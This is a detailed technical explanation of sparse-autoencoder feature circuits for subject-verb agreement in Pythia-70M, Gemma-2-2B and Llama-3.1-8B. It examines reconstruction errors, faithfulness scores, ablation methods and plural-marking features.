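Gemma's circuit has 223 nodes, but this does not necessarily mean a more complicated mechanism, since just carrying the noun's number forward takes a node in every layer and Gemma has more than four times as many layers as Pythia. Gemma's circuit has about 9 nodes per layer, against 14 in Pythia's, even though Marks and colleagues used a slightly lower threshold for Gemma. The same groups of features appear, spread over overlapping ranges of layers. Features for the noun's number occur from layer 0 to layer 22, and features for the verb's form from layer 16 to layer 25.

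The additional group is what Marks and colleagues call noun-phrase number trackers, which are in the residual stream between layers 11 and 18. In their description, a tracker detects the number of the noun that heads a phrase and stays active on every token until the phrase ends. It promotes the matching verb form at each of these tokens, most strongly at the last. The trackers would be the closest thing in either circuit to a feature for a constituent, because they span many words and depend on the head.

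The one tracker shown in detail, from layer 12, behaves a little differently. It fires on the tokens of noun phrases with a plural head, but not on singular phrases inside them. In *The girls that the teacher sees*, it should fire on *girls*, stop on *the teacher* and fire again on *sees*. Stopping on *the teacher* helps predict the next word, because that verb has to be singular and a feature promoting plural verbs would make the wrong form more likely. This pattern also suggests that the feature may represent the number the next verb is likely to need, and follow the noun phrase only because the two usually coincide. Plural objects could test this. In *He thanked the girls near the car*, no verb has to agree with the plural phrase, so a phrase tracker should fire on it, but a feature for the next verb should not.

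"Stays active" is also a loose description for a transformer. An LSTM passes one state from word to word and can hold grammatical number in it. In Gemma, each token has its own vector, so a tracker that is active at *sees* is computed anew there, using information that attention fetched from earlier tokens. Pythia's circuit has no nodes on the words between *that* and the end of the clause, and the number seems to skip them, while Gemma's trackers make it available at more points.

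### Prepositional phrases and relative clauses

Marks and colleagues report that, in both models, the circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase shares over 85% of its features with the one for relative clauses. They also found that many of the same features respond to the start of both constructions. The models seem to use one class for both, which could be called "modifier after a noun", although grammar textbooks separate them and Universal Dependencies gives them different relations.

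The 85% overlap is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In Pythia's circuit, 48 of the 69 features concern the number of the subject, 16 concern the end of the modifier and the verb, and 5 are at the start of the modifier. If the prepositional-phrase circuit had exactly the first 64 of these, the overlap would still be 93%. One would expect a high overlap between any two constructions that begin with a plural noun and end with the choice of a verb.

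The two published Gemma circuits also use very different thresholds, 0.073 for the relative clause and 0.5 for the prepositional phrase. At the higher threshold, only one node before layer 13 remains. Marks and colleagues do not say which circuit's features they use as the denominator for the percentage, and this choice can change the result greatly when one circuit is much smaller than the other. The Pythia percentage is easier to interpret because both Pythia circuits use a threshold of 0.1.

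The individual features are better evidence for a single class, especially the Pythia feature labelled "prepositions and relative pronouns". No textbook category contains exactly these words, but after either kind, the next noun is usually not the subject of the main verb, and the model still needs the number of the noun before the preposition or pronoun to get agreement right.

Even so, the models must distinguish the two constructions. After *The athlete that the managers*, the next verb agrees with *managers*, whereas after *The secretaries near the cars* it agrees with *secretaries*. A model with a single class for both would get one of these wrong. The circuits for agreement across a modifier do not show the distinction because Marks and colleagues measured the score at the end of the modifier, where the next verb agrees with the first noun in both constructions. At most, then, the models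 treat the two alike when carrying the first noun's number past the modifier.

The circuits for simple sentences and for agreement within a relative clause resemble each other and have less in common with the other two. In both, features for the subject's number in early layers feed features for the verb's form in later layers. No modifier separates the subject from its verb in these structures, but many of the noun and verb features are the same as in the longer sentences.

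This split matches what Finlayson and colleagues had found in GPT-2's neurons. When the verb directly followed its subject, the effects of the most important neurons grew steadily towards the last layers. When anything stood between them, the effects peaked in layer 0 and in the upper-middle layers and fell to zero at the top. In Transformer-XL, another model they studied, the overlap between the most important neurons for different structures depended more on whether the noun inside the modifier was singular or plural than on whether the modifier was a prepositional phrase or a relative clause.

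However, a single adverb between subject and verb was enough to produce GPT-2's pattern with two peaks, and an adverb like *openly* in *The father openly avoids* modifies the verb. The relevant class may therefore include anything that can separate a subject from its verb, rather than only modifiers of nouns. Marks and colleagues dropped sentences with such adverbs, so their circuits can't be used to tell which is right. A simple test would be to check whether the features at *that* and *near* also fire on adverbs after a subject.

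In later work on neurons, Yao and colleagues searched for an agreement circuit in Pythia-1B using only sentences with prepositional phrases. The circuit they found, 18 neurons and one attention head, also worked on simple sentences and both kinds of relative clause. This too is evidence that the model uses a shared mechanism for number. Because the circuit also works on sentences without a modifier, the result is not evidence that the model groups modifiers into a class.

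Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, compared 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each phenomenon, they picked the 1% of residual-stream neurons whose activations differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Pairs of subject-verb agreement phenomena shared 40% of these neurons on average, while the average overlap between agreement and other kinds of phenomena was only 6% to 8%. The 40% can't be compared with the 85% from the feature circuits, because a neuron that reacts to an error may not help choose the verb. But it does suggest that sharing across types of agreement isn't limited to one method or to very small models.

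### Labels and ratings

The description of both circuits as an algorithm depends on feature labels that Marks and colleagues wrote themselves, following the usual procedure with text from The Pile. They could not label error nodes this way, so they grouped these by their position in the circuit, or left them ungrouped where the position was ambiguous.

To check whether other people find the features meaningful, Marks and colleagues asked crowdworkers to describe features and neurons from Pythia and then rate them from 0 to 100. The raters saw the tokens on which a feature fired most strongly, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers switched it off, and example passages. The features and neurons from the agreement task were the 30 with the largest indirect effects. A second set came from a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography.

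| Source | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Profession classifier | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Features scored much higher than neurons throughout. Features from the agreement circuit scored about 10 points higher than random features, but well below those from the profession classifier, many of which concern nursing or female names. Part of that gap may come from the raters. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often described features by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. The raters came from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so they were not representative of the public.

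A high rating means that a person saw a pattern in the examples, but the raters did not judge whether the labels in the published circuit were correct. The most active examples can also make a feature look more specific than it is. The Arabic-script feature of Bricken and colleagues, for example, was far less specific when it fired weakly, and a short prompt such as *The girls that the teacher sees* may well produce weak activations.

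Some of Pythia's labels look doubtful on these grounds. One node at the subject is labeled "inanimate plural nouns", although the subjects in the published examples are all people. To enter the circuit, this feature must activate with different strengths on words like *girl* and *girls*, so either the label is too narrow or the feature also fires outside its category. Another node at the subject is labeled "plural noun objects". If this means grammatical objects, the label doesn't match the noun's role as subject, though that role cannot yet be determined from *The girls* alone. Most of the other labels at the subject concern plural nouns and very few concern singular ones, an imbalance that Solinsky and Pakhomov later studied in the same model.

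In the talk, Marks and colleagues remarked that Pythia's circuit "corresponds to the human intuition". That is encouraging, but the annotators knew the task and what a sensible solution would look like. Marks and colleagues also warn in the paper that labels may vary between annotators and with the task. Having two people label the same nodes independently, one of them without knowing the task, would show how much of the match with intuition comes from the features.

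Much of the circuit would have matched intuition whatever the model did between the embeddings and the last layer. An embedding feature at the subject enters the circuit only if it distinguishes *girl* from *girls*, so it has to look like a feature for number or for a particular word. A last-layer residual-stream feature at *sees* acts almost directly on the output, so it enters only if it favours *have* over *has* or the reverse. The main discovery, if it holds up, is in the middle of the circuit. In Pythia, the middle is the group of 9 nodes at *that*, 4 of which are error nodes with no interpretation of their own.

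### A fifth of the preference

A faithfulness of 0.21 is a share of the difference in log probability between the two verbs, not the share of prompts the circuit gets right. With the invented scores from the previous section, the correct verb would be about 20 times as likely as the incorrect one in the full model, 2.2 times as likely in the circuit, and 1.2 times as likely in the model with every node ablated. A circuit like this could pick the correct verb on most prompts, but by a much smaller margin than the full model.

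The nodes outside the circuit might contain more features of the same kinds, each too weak to pass the threshold, in which case the labelled circuit would be a fair sample of the whole. They might also contain other mechanisms, such as features for individual nouns, which averaging tends to exclude. The subject group already includes features labelled "athletes", "doctors" and "mothers", so Pythia clearly represents number partly through features for particular words. The circuit's score cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and in Pythia it does not test the embedding features or the first two layers.

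The score measures only how much information about the subject's number gets through. It does not test the boundary detectors as such, because the ablation leaves in place the information that a relative clause has begun.

Larger circuits recover more of the preference. Marks and colleagues found that, on average across the four sentence types, it took about 100 nodes in Pythia and about 500 in Gemma to recover most of it, including error nodes.

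## What the reconstruction errors carry in the agreement circuits

The two labelled circuits recover about a fifth of the preference for the correct verb. To see what larger circuits recover, Marks and colleagues lowered the node threshold step by step and scored each resulting circuit on held-out pairs, averaging the scores across all four sentence structures. A lower threshold admits error nodes as well as features, so part of what these circuits recover comes from vectors that nobody can label.

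### Feature circuits and neuron circuits

When Marks and colleagues ran the same search on neurons, they needed about 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B to recover half the preference. The feature circuits recover most of it with about 100 and 500 nodes, respectively. The completeness scores show a similar gap. Ablating a few nodes of a feature circuit eliminates the preference, but with neurons it takes ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

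Faithfulness varies across the four structures. Pythia's labelled circuit for relative clauses has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, although circuits not much larger recover most of the preference on average. Relative clauses probably need more nodes than the other structures. In a simple prompt like *The parents*, the noun is the last token, so the model does not have to move the noun's number to a later position.

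The neurons in this comparison are single coordinates of the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, not the neurons in the MLP's hidden layer. The model applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of the hidden layer but not to each coordinate of these other vectors, so a direction that encodes grammatical number could just as well be spread across all 512 coordinates of Pythia's vectors as lie along one.

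Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that grammatical number has equal weight on all 512 coordinates and the signal passes through six places in a row. Keeping half the signal then takes 256 coordinates at each place, or 1,536 neurons in total, whereas six features could carry all of it. A circuit of 1,500 neurons could therefore be a very simple mechanism described in an unfavourable coordinate system. Arora and colleagues later found much smaller neuron circuits by choosing better neurons.

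The comparison also favours features because an error node counts as one node, even though in Pythia it is a vector of 512 numbers. The 17 error nodes in the labelled relative-clause circuit contain 8,704 numbers, compared with 69 feature strengths. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes comparing error nodes with neurons unfair, so they also plotted the curves with error nodes removed.

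### Removing the error nodes

Removing only the error nodes of the attention and MLP outputs did limited damage. Removing all error nodes, including those of the residual stream, severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest faithfulness that a circuit of any size could reach, so adding more features does not make up for the missing errors.

Quality measurements for Pythia's dictionaries may explain why the residual stream stands out. Marks and colleagues replaced one activation at a time with its reconstruction, leaving out the error, and measured how much the model's average loss increased on general text.

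| Place in the model | Variance left in the error | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 4% | 0.17 |
| Attention outputs | 8–17% | 0.01–0.05 |
| MLP outputs | 1–15% | 0.06–0.15 |
| Residual stream | 4–15% | 0.24–0.58 |

An increase of 0.58 means that the geometric mean probability of the actual next token falls by a factor of about 1.8. In the table, the attention dictionaries miss at least as much variance as the residual-stream ones but do far less harm, so the share of variance missed is a poor guide to the damage. An attention output is only one term in the running sum, and the rest of the sum reaches the next layer intact. A residual-stream dictionary has to rebuild the whole sum, so later layers have no other source for what it misses. But these figures cover every kind of next token, and an error that matters for predicting names may not matter for choosing between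 *has* and *have*.

Error nodes enter the agreement circuit by the same test as features, so the errors in it must carry information that depends on the subject's number and affects the verb. That information could be number in general or traces of particular words like *girls*.

In the completeness test, Marks and colleagues eliminate the preference by ablating a few features, even though they leave every error node in place. If the errors formed a separate route from the subject to the verb, part of the preference should survive. The model seems to need both the labelled features and the errors, which are the unlabelled remainder of the same vectors, to carry number to the verb.

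Part of the lower ceiling may still be general disruption, because mean ablation combines the features of one sentence with an error averaged over many, and the model may never produce that combination. One could check this by replacing the average error with the error from another sentence whose subject is a different noun with the same number. If the preference recovered, the averaging would have caused the damage; otherwise, the errors would have to carry something specific to the original sentence.

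### The early layers

All these scores leave out the first third of the circuit (everything before layer 2 in Pythia), whose nodes mostly respond to particular words. A feature for *athletes* that is important in the discovery set would be useless on a test set without that word, and the features for the test nouns would be missing from the circuit.

This reasonably avoids penalising the circuit for its choice of vocabulary, but it also removes the step where the model identifies a noun as plural, because the test begins with that information already in the residual stream. A circuit could therefore score well without showing how the model treats *children* and *girls* alike, and that step is where one would look for a general category of plural nouns instead of a list of words. Using the same nouns in both sets, in new combinations, would make it possible to test the whole circuit, but it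 would be a weaker check on generalisation.

The faithfulness test leaves the first third of the model intact, so it never removes the errors of the early dictionaries. The embedding dictionary and the residual-stream dictionaries of layers 0 and 1 increase the loss by 0.17, 0.24 and 0.45, respectively. Even the curves without error nodes therefore start from an intact vector that includes whatever these dictionaries miss. In Gemma, a third of the model is eight or nine layers, so the score excludes more of the computation there.

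### What researchers know about the errors

In early 2024, the researcher Wes Gurnee tested whether reconstruction errors act like random noise by replacing activations in GPT-2 either with their reconstructions or with random points at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions considerably more, and Gurnee called the errors pathological. Random errors would hardly matter for agreement, because a random vector in 512 dimensions typically has only about 4% of its length along any given direction, including the direction for grammatical number.

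Later experiments made the SAE errors look more ordinary. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) confirmed the result but also tested random changes that vary as real activations do. The effects of these changes were generally closer to those of the SAE errors, though how close depended on the layer, and in layer 6 they were nearly the same. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that reconstructions mostly behave like real activations. It moved one activation towards another in small steps and recorded where the output changed most sharply. This happened around step 41 whether the target was a real activation or its reconstruction, and around step 52 for a random target.

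An SAE error therefore resembles a missing piece of a normal activation more than a malfunction. This is a mixed result for circuits, because dictionaries don't introduce a new kind of disturbance, but their errors lie along directions that the model uses. The missing piece can be large. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that running a model on reconstructions can hurt it as much as cutting its pretraining compute to 10%.

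Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of the error one can predict from the activation itself. They used about 247,000 activations from Gemma-2 (2B and 9B) and Llama-3.1-8B. The Gemma dictionaries come from Gemma Scope, the same collection that Marks and colleagues used for agreement. For each dictionary they fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the error from $x$, which splits the error into two parts:

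$$\varepsilon(x) = Bx + \varepsilon_{\text{nonlinear}}(x).$$

The linear part, $Bx$, explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. A linear function of $x$ explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

Missing features would appear in the linear part of the error. Suppose the model represents the subject's number along a unit vector $u$, and the dictionary has no feature for it or for anything similar. The error then contains $(u \cdot x)\,u$, which is a linear function of $x$. A threshold produces nonlinear error. Gemma Scope's SAEs set a feature to zero when it falls below a learned threshold, so a weak plural signal goes entirely into the error while a strong one goes into the feature. In an agreement circuit, the same information could appear as a feature on one prompt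 and as part of an error node on another.

Engels and colleagues found that, in the middle layers, larger dictionaries reduced the linear part of the reconstruction error but left the nonlinear part roughly constant, as long as the number of active features stayed the same. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. A more powerful method for choosing feature strengths reduced total unexplained variance by 3–5% but barely affected the nonlinear part.

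To see whether the linear and nonlinear parts differ in kind, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. The SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59% for the nonlinear part. Features from the linear part also scored about five percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. These differences are small, so the claim that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features is plausible but not firmly established. Both parts harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so either may matter to the choice of verb.

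More recent work leaves both explanations open. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma-2-9B on clinical text alone. On such text, their error was smaller than Gemma Scope's and a larger share of it was nonlinear, which suggests that general dictionaries leave out features they could have represented. An SAE trained on text with many long subjects and relative clauses might capture some of the error at the word *that* as features, but the remaining nonlinear error would still need an explanation.

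*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) gives evidence that different methods share a limit. It introduces an alternative to SAEs for attention layers and finds that, in Pythia-160M, the size of the alternative's error on each token correlates with the size of an SAE's error. The paper suggests a mismatch between sparse dictionaries and the way models represent information, but also mentions very rare features as a possible cause. If rare features were the only cause, the errors should not contain the number signal, because grammatical number is common.

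The size of the errors on agreement prompts is also unclear. Engels and colleagues skipped the first 200 tokens of each passage because earlier tokens are easier to reconstruct. Agreement prompts have fewer than ten tokens, so their errors may be smaller than the published averages. But *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that inputs unlike the training data often give larger errors and activate more features, and template sentences such as *The athlete that the managers like* are grammatical but unusual in web text. Measuring the error on the prompts themselves would settle this and requires no new training.

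### Does an error node hide what is unexplained?

One objection is that error nodes make a circuit look more complete than it is, because faithfulness counts everything inside the circuit, including vectors without a label. In Pythia's relative-clause circuit, 4 of the 9 nodes at *that* are error nodes, and the most interesting step seems to happen there. Engels and colleagues complain that circuit analysis relies on "large noise terms that complicate circuit interpretation". They could predict up to about 10% of the error from the outputs of dictionaries earlier in the model, so tracing the errors back to features solves only a small part of the problem.

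The argument for keeping the reconstruction errors is that leaving them out would be worse. Lamsiyah and colleagues compare two ways of editing a feature. The first changes the feature's strength and keeps the error, so the activation moves only along that feature's direction. The second replaces the activation with the edited reconstruction, which also deletes the error, so the effect of losing the error is mixed with the effect of editing the feature. By keeping the errors as nodes, Marks and colleagues can study the unmodified model and see where the dictionary fails to capture its activations. Circuits built from transcoders also keep error nodes, as in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

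Marks and colleagues add that error nodes had a smaller share of the total effect in circuits built with better SAEs, and they suggest using this share to measure the quality of a dictionary. This measure is attractive because it evaluates the dictionary on a particular behaviour instead of on average reconstruction. But summing the effects of nodes in a chain counts the same signal repeatedly, so a 20% share of the total is not 20% of the model's preference. It would be clearer to report each circuit's faithfulness with and without its error nodes. For the labelled Pythia circuit, only the score with error nodes is available; it is 0.21, and the interpretable features alone presumably recover less.

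A small error is no guarantee of good features either. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that vary along a single direction $v$. Take a second direction $u$ at right angles to $v$, and let the dictionary contain

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u.$$

If both features fire with strength $a/(2\cos\theta)$, their $u$ components cancel and the sum is exactly $a v$. Two more features with opposite signs handle negative $a$. This works for any angle between 0° and 90° and any $u$ perpendicular to $v$, so infinitely many dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly.

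At 80°, for instance, each feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with the direction that the model uses. If $v$ stood for number, neither feature's direction would justify labelling it "plural". Switching off one of them would leave an error almost three times as long as the original signal, mostly along $u$, which the model never used. An intervention could therefore have a large effect and still reveal little about the model's own mechanism. Real activations vary in many directions and real SAEs face other constraints, so the example proves that zero error is insufficient without implying that agreement features are of this kind.

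### How much the scores depend on the test

A circuit's measured faithfulness also depends on the ablation used to test it. Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation: the size of the units, whether to ablate nodes or connections, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to remove the signal or restore it, and whether to act on the circuit or on everything outside it. Of the seven earlier circuit studies they compared, no two made all six choices the same way.

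The agreement test removes the signal outside the circuit. One could instead run the model on the other prompt of the pair and insert the clean values of the circuit's nodes. This test is not equivalent because, as Miller and colleagues point out, the clean signal may then travel through connections outside the circuit, which lets the rest of the model contribute to the result.

The choice of replacement value matters especially for error nodes. Setting the errors to zero would also remove the part shared by all sentences of a template, so it would probably lower the ceiling even further, and some of the extra loss would be unrelated to number. Using the errors from the other prompt would be a harder test, because later layers would receive the wrong number instead of no number. Marks and colleagues published curves only for replacement with averages, so the counts of 100 and 500 nodes apply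 only to that method. Miller and colleagues' experiments on other circuits don't provide a way to convert these counts to another method.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, tried to make such comparisons fairer. They use the same ratio for faithfulness as Marks and colleagues, but fix the pairs of prompts and score each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. This removes the choice of a threshold. They then summarise the curve $f(k)$, where $k$ is the share of connections in the circuit, by two areas:

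$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk.$$

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher for methods that find parts of the model that help with the task. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is best at 0 and increases with any departure from the full model's performance, including an improvement on it. If a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.4 over half the range and 0.6 over the other half, CPR is a seemingly ideal 1.0, but CMD is 0.4.

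The distinction applies to agreement because Marks and colleagues also include nodes that favour the wrong verb. Adding such a node can lower faithfulness while making the circuit a better description of the model. Mueller and colleagues point out that studies often select nodes for one of these goals and score them on the other.

None of the benchmark's four tasks concerns agreement. One is completing sentences that contain two names, one is arithmetic, and two are kinds of multiple-choice question. Its circuits are also made of larger units, such as attention heads and MLPs. To plot feature circuits on the same curve, we would have to decide whether an error node counts as one unit or several hundred, and the advantage of features over neurons depends heavily on that choice.

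A separate part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. SAE features did no better there than the coordinates of the hidden vectors, the same type of neuron as in Marks and colleagues' comparison. A method that learns directions from labelled examples did best. This is compatible with the agreement result, because features can recover a behaviour with fewer units even if no single feature matches a chosen variable. But it weakens any argument that a feature circuit's small size shows its features are the model's own variables.

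In a 2025 competition based on the benchmark, combining several methods and discarding components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well for finding circuits (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). Marks and colleagues average effects over many pairs, so their circuits can include nodes whose effects vary widely from pair to pair. Filtering out such nodes would be easy to add to their method, and error nodes seem likely candidates for removal because one error vector can carry different information in every sentence.

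## Plural as the marked number in Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B

Solinsky and Pakhomov searched Pythia-70M with new dictionaries and found the same imbalance towards plural features that appears in the circuit Marks and colleagues labelled. They conclude that Pythia marks plural nouns as plural and treats singular as the default. They report similar results for the noun features of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

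### A score for many verbs and a swap of one feature

Solinsky and Pakhomov trained SAEs on the output of each attention and MLP sublayer in Pythia. They left out the residual stream because it mixes contributions from all earlier components. They also trained SAEs on the embedding matrix and on the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into scores for tokens. The SAEs explained 80–90% of the variance, with one exception. SAEs trained on a copy of Pythia with random weights explained about as much, so the variance explained is not evidence that the features are meaningful.

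Features are named by location. For example, 4:mlp:961 is feature 961 of the MLP output in layer 4, counting layers from 0. The prefixes *we* and *wu* stand for the embedding and unembedding matrices.

They reused Marks and colleagues' sentence sets, except the simple sentences, and added a fourth set of 200 pairs with longer relative clauses, such as *The birds that he's out in the woods looking for*.

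They score the model's preference over 367 verb pairs by taking the log probability of each singular form minus that of its plural form and computing a weighted sum of the differences. Both forms have to be single tokens, and words like *houses* that are often nouns are excluded. The weight is $-1/\ln p$, where $p$ is the total probability of the two forms. It is 0.43 for a pair with a probability of 0.1 and 0.14 for one with a probability of 0.001, so unlikely verbs count less. Pythia's choices among unlikely verbs are noisy. For example, after *The dogs that the cat sees*, it gives the incorrect *shoots* a probability of 0.00007 and the correct *shoot* only 0.00005.

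The first filter is Cliff's delta, which measures how well a feature separates singular from plural prompts. It is the probability that the feature has a higher value on a random plural prompt than on a random singular one, minus the probability of the reverse. Solinsky and Pakhomov kept features with a delta above 0.7 or below −0.7. At 0.7, the plural prompt has the higher value in 85% of random pairings, assuming no ties.

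The main measure is *strength*, the fraction of an effect that swapping one feature reproduces. Let $c$ be a feature that may be a cause and $e$ a later feature. The singularising strength is

$$\text{strength}_s(c \to e) = \frac{e(\text{plural} \mid \mathrm{do}(c = c_{\text{singular}})) - e(\text{plural})}{e(\text{singular}) - e(\text{plural})}.$$

The denominator is the difference in $e$ between the two prompts of a pair. The numerator is the change in $e$ when the model runs on the plural prompt with $c$ set to its value from the singular prompt. The pluralising strength is calculated the same way, with the two prompts swapped. Replacing $e$ with the verb score measures how strongly a feature affects the choice of verb.

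Feature 0:mlp:134 activates strongly on plural nouns, and 5:attn:966 promotes plural verbs at the last token. Across relative clauses, the average singularising strength from the noun feature to the verb feature is 0.75. If 5:attn:966 has a value of 4 after *The dogs that the woman sees* and 0 after *The dog that the woman sees*, a strength of 0.75 means that replacing the value of 0:mlp:134 on *dogs* with its value on *dog* lowers 5:attn:966 from 4 to 1.

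Solinsky and Pakhomov treat a strength above 0.2 in either direction as important. An intervention can pass this threshold on the verb score without changing the model's choice between singular and plural, because the score includes penalties. These shrink the score towards zero when an intervention changes how likely the model is to produce a given verb pair, or a verb at all. Suppose the score is 2 on a singular prompt and −2 on its plural partner, and an intervention disrupts the model but leaves every choice between singular and plural unchanged. If the disruption triggers a penalty of 0.5, the score on the plural prompt moves from −2 to −1, which counts as a strength of 0.25.

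### Shortcuts that gave the wrong features

Solinsky and Pakhomov adopted this procedure after simpler ones misled them. Scoring a single pair of verbs can pick up features for tense and aspect, because *is* and *are* also introduce the progressive (*is running*), and *has* and *have* the perfect (*has run*). A single pair of sentences causes a similar problem. A search using *The child plays* and *The children play* would find we:108, which is mostly for plural people, and would miss 4:attn:429, which matters only when other words separate the subject from the verb.

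Gradients took less compute than full interventions but were an unreliable substitute for them. In Pythia, the researchers searched the 60 candidates with the strongest gradients and found three plural features in layer 0 on sentences with a modifier between subject and verb. On sentences where the verb is inside the relative clause, the same search found only one of the three, although the other two also had strong effects when the researchers intervened on them. In Gemma and Llama, the gradient filter missed important embedding features, so the researchers tested every embedding feature individually (16,384 in Gemma and 32,768 in Llama). This fits Marks and colleagues' finding that a simple gradient estimate underestimates effects in early layers.

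Feature 4:mlp:961 passed all of these checks. Setting it to a high value at the last token of the relative-clause prompts consistently made plural verbs more likely. Without intervention, however, its value at *sees* in *The dogs that the woman sees* depends on the number of *woman*, the noun inside the clause, and not on that of *dogs*. Pythia therefore can't be using it to make the next verb agree with *dogs*. Its normal role is probably in agreement inside the clause, since the circuit for that task includes layer-4 MLP features that the other circuits lack.

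Adding enough of any direction that raises the scores of plural verbs will promote them, whether or not the model ever adds that direction itself. The value of 4:mlp:961 hardly changes with the main subject, so Marks and colleagues' indirect effect would have ruled it out. Solinsky and Pakhomov concluded that a candidate must also take clearly different values on singular and plural prompts in normal operation, which Cliff's delta tests.

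Some features that passed both tests remained unexplained. They affected the verb, but the search found no important connection between them and any other feature in the circuit.

### Zero, one or two transfers between tokens

Solinsky and Pakhomov classify the routes they found by how many times attention moves grammatical number from one token to another. In *The athlete that the managers*, the next verb agrees with the last word, so no transfer is needed. When a modifier separates the subject from the verb, Pythia uses two routes at once: one goes straight from the subject to the last token, and the other goes through the token right after the subject, which is *that* or a preposition.

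At this stage, 2:attn:4007 is high after plural subjects and 2:attn:1119 is high after singular ones. At the last token, 2:attn:4007 raises 4:attn:429, which promotes plural verbs, and 2:attn:1119 lowers it. A plural subject therefore makes plural verbs more likely partly by lowering 2:attn:1119, which raises 4:attn:429.

The last step also works largely by suppression. The unembedding feature wu:3016 promotes singular verbs such as *is*, *has* and *says*, and it is active by default. In all four sentence sets, the most important mechanism was the suppression of wu:3016 by a plural noun. Features that promote plural verbs mattered less. Solinsky and Pakhomov did not find out what activates wu:3016. Doing so would require comparing these prompts with others where the next word should not be a verb.

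They found no route that had three transfers or stopped on any other token. Even with long relative clauses, where the circuit was too large to draw, every important feature was on the subject, *that* or the last token.

The direct route and the route through the word after the subject correspond to Marks and colleagues' two pathways. Their boundary detectors are also on that word and also begin in layer 2. Since the two teams trained separate dictionaries, the indirect route is unlikely to be an artefact of one dictionary.

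It is still unclear whether the features at the stop detect a boundary as well as carry number. In every sentence set with a stop, the word after the subject is also the first word of a modifier, so a feature for the start of a modifier and a feature for the word after a noun would behave the same. The prompt *The dogs here that the woman sees* would distinguish them, because a stop on *here* would suggest that the position after the noun matters, while a stop on *that* would suggest that the clause boundary does.

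Yao and colleagues found a similar stop at the preposition in Pythia-1B without using dictionaries. They swapped what the most important attention head reads from one token at a time and measured how far each swap moved the model towards the other verb. At the end of training, the connection from the subject scored 0.38 and the one from the preposition 0.18, while no other word scored above 0.02. At step 18,000 of 143,000, the subject already scored 0.32 but the preposition only 0.04, so in this head, at least, the direct connection from the subject developed first.

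### Plural features in the wrong place

With long relative clauses, 4:attn:429 activates strongly on every token of the clause when the main subject is plural. The last token gets its information from the subject and from *that*, so the feature's activations on the words in between can occur without affecting the main verb. They are therefore consistent with Marks and colleagues' circuit, which has no nodes between *that* and the end of the clause.

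They do affect the verb inside the clause. After *The lawyers that the minister*, the next verb should be singular, but 4:attn:429 on *minister* promotes a plural one. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the feature from the last token of such prompts, the preference for singular verbs increased. This confusion is worse when the main subject is plural and the noun in the clause is singular than in the opposite case, probably because the route with a stop promotes plural verbs more strongly than singular ones. The noun-phrase tracker in Gemma, which does not fire on singular phrases inside a plural one, would avoid this problem.

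The circuits don't show how attention at the last token locates the subject. An attention head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each earlier one. Solinsky and Pakhomov expected to find a feature for subjects in these vectors. They studied the query of the head that carries 56% of the effect of 0:mlp:134 on 5:attn:966, removing each of 1,024 dictionary features in turn. About 11.0% of the features weakened the connection by more than half when removed, compared with 11.6% of random directions.

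The dictionary was therefore no better than chance at explaining where the head attends, but it did better at explaining what the head copies. In the relative-clause set, a single feature of one head's value vector, which holds the content to copy, accounted for more than half of the effect in about 54% of the connections. The resulting circuit has many features for number and none for being the subject, although being the subject determines which noun's number the verb must match.

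### The strengths in three models

For Gemma and Llama, Solinsky and Pakhomov measured only how features of the token embeddings affect the verb score, and did not trace circuits. These features reflect the noun itself, before the model has processed any context. The table gives the number of embedding features with a strength of at least 0.2 and the two strengths of the strongest one.

| Model | Verb position | Features | Strongest | Singularising | Pluralising |
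|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | across relative clause | 8 | we:97 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| | across prepositional phrase | 8 | we:97 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| | within relative clause | 7 | we:97 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | across relative clause | 3 | we:533 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| | across prepositional phrase | 1 | we:533 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| | within relative clause | 2 | we:533 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | across relative clause | 2 | we:440 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
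| | across prepositional phrase | 2 | we:440 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| | within relative clause | 3 | we:440 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

A strength of 1.10 means that the swap makes the plural prompt favour singular verbs more than the real singular prompt does.

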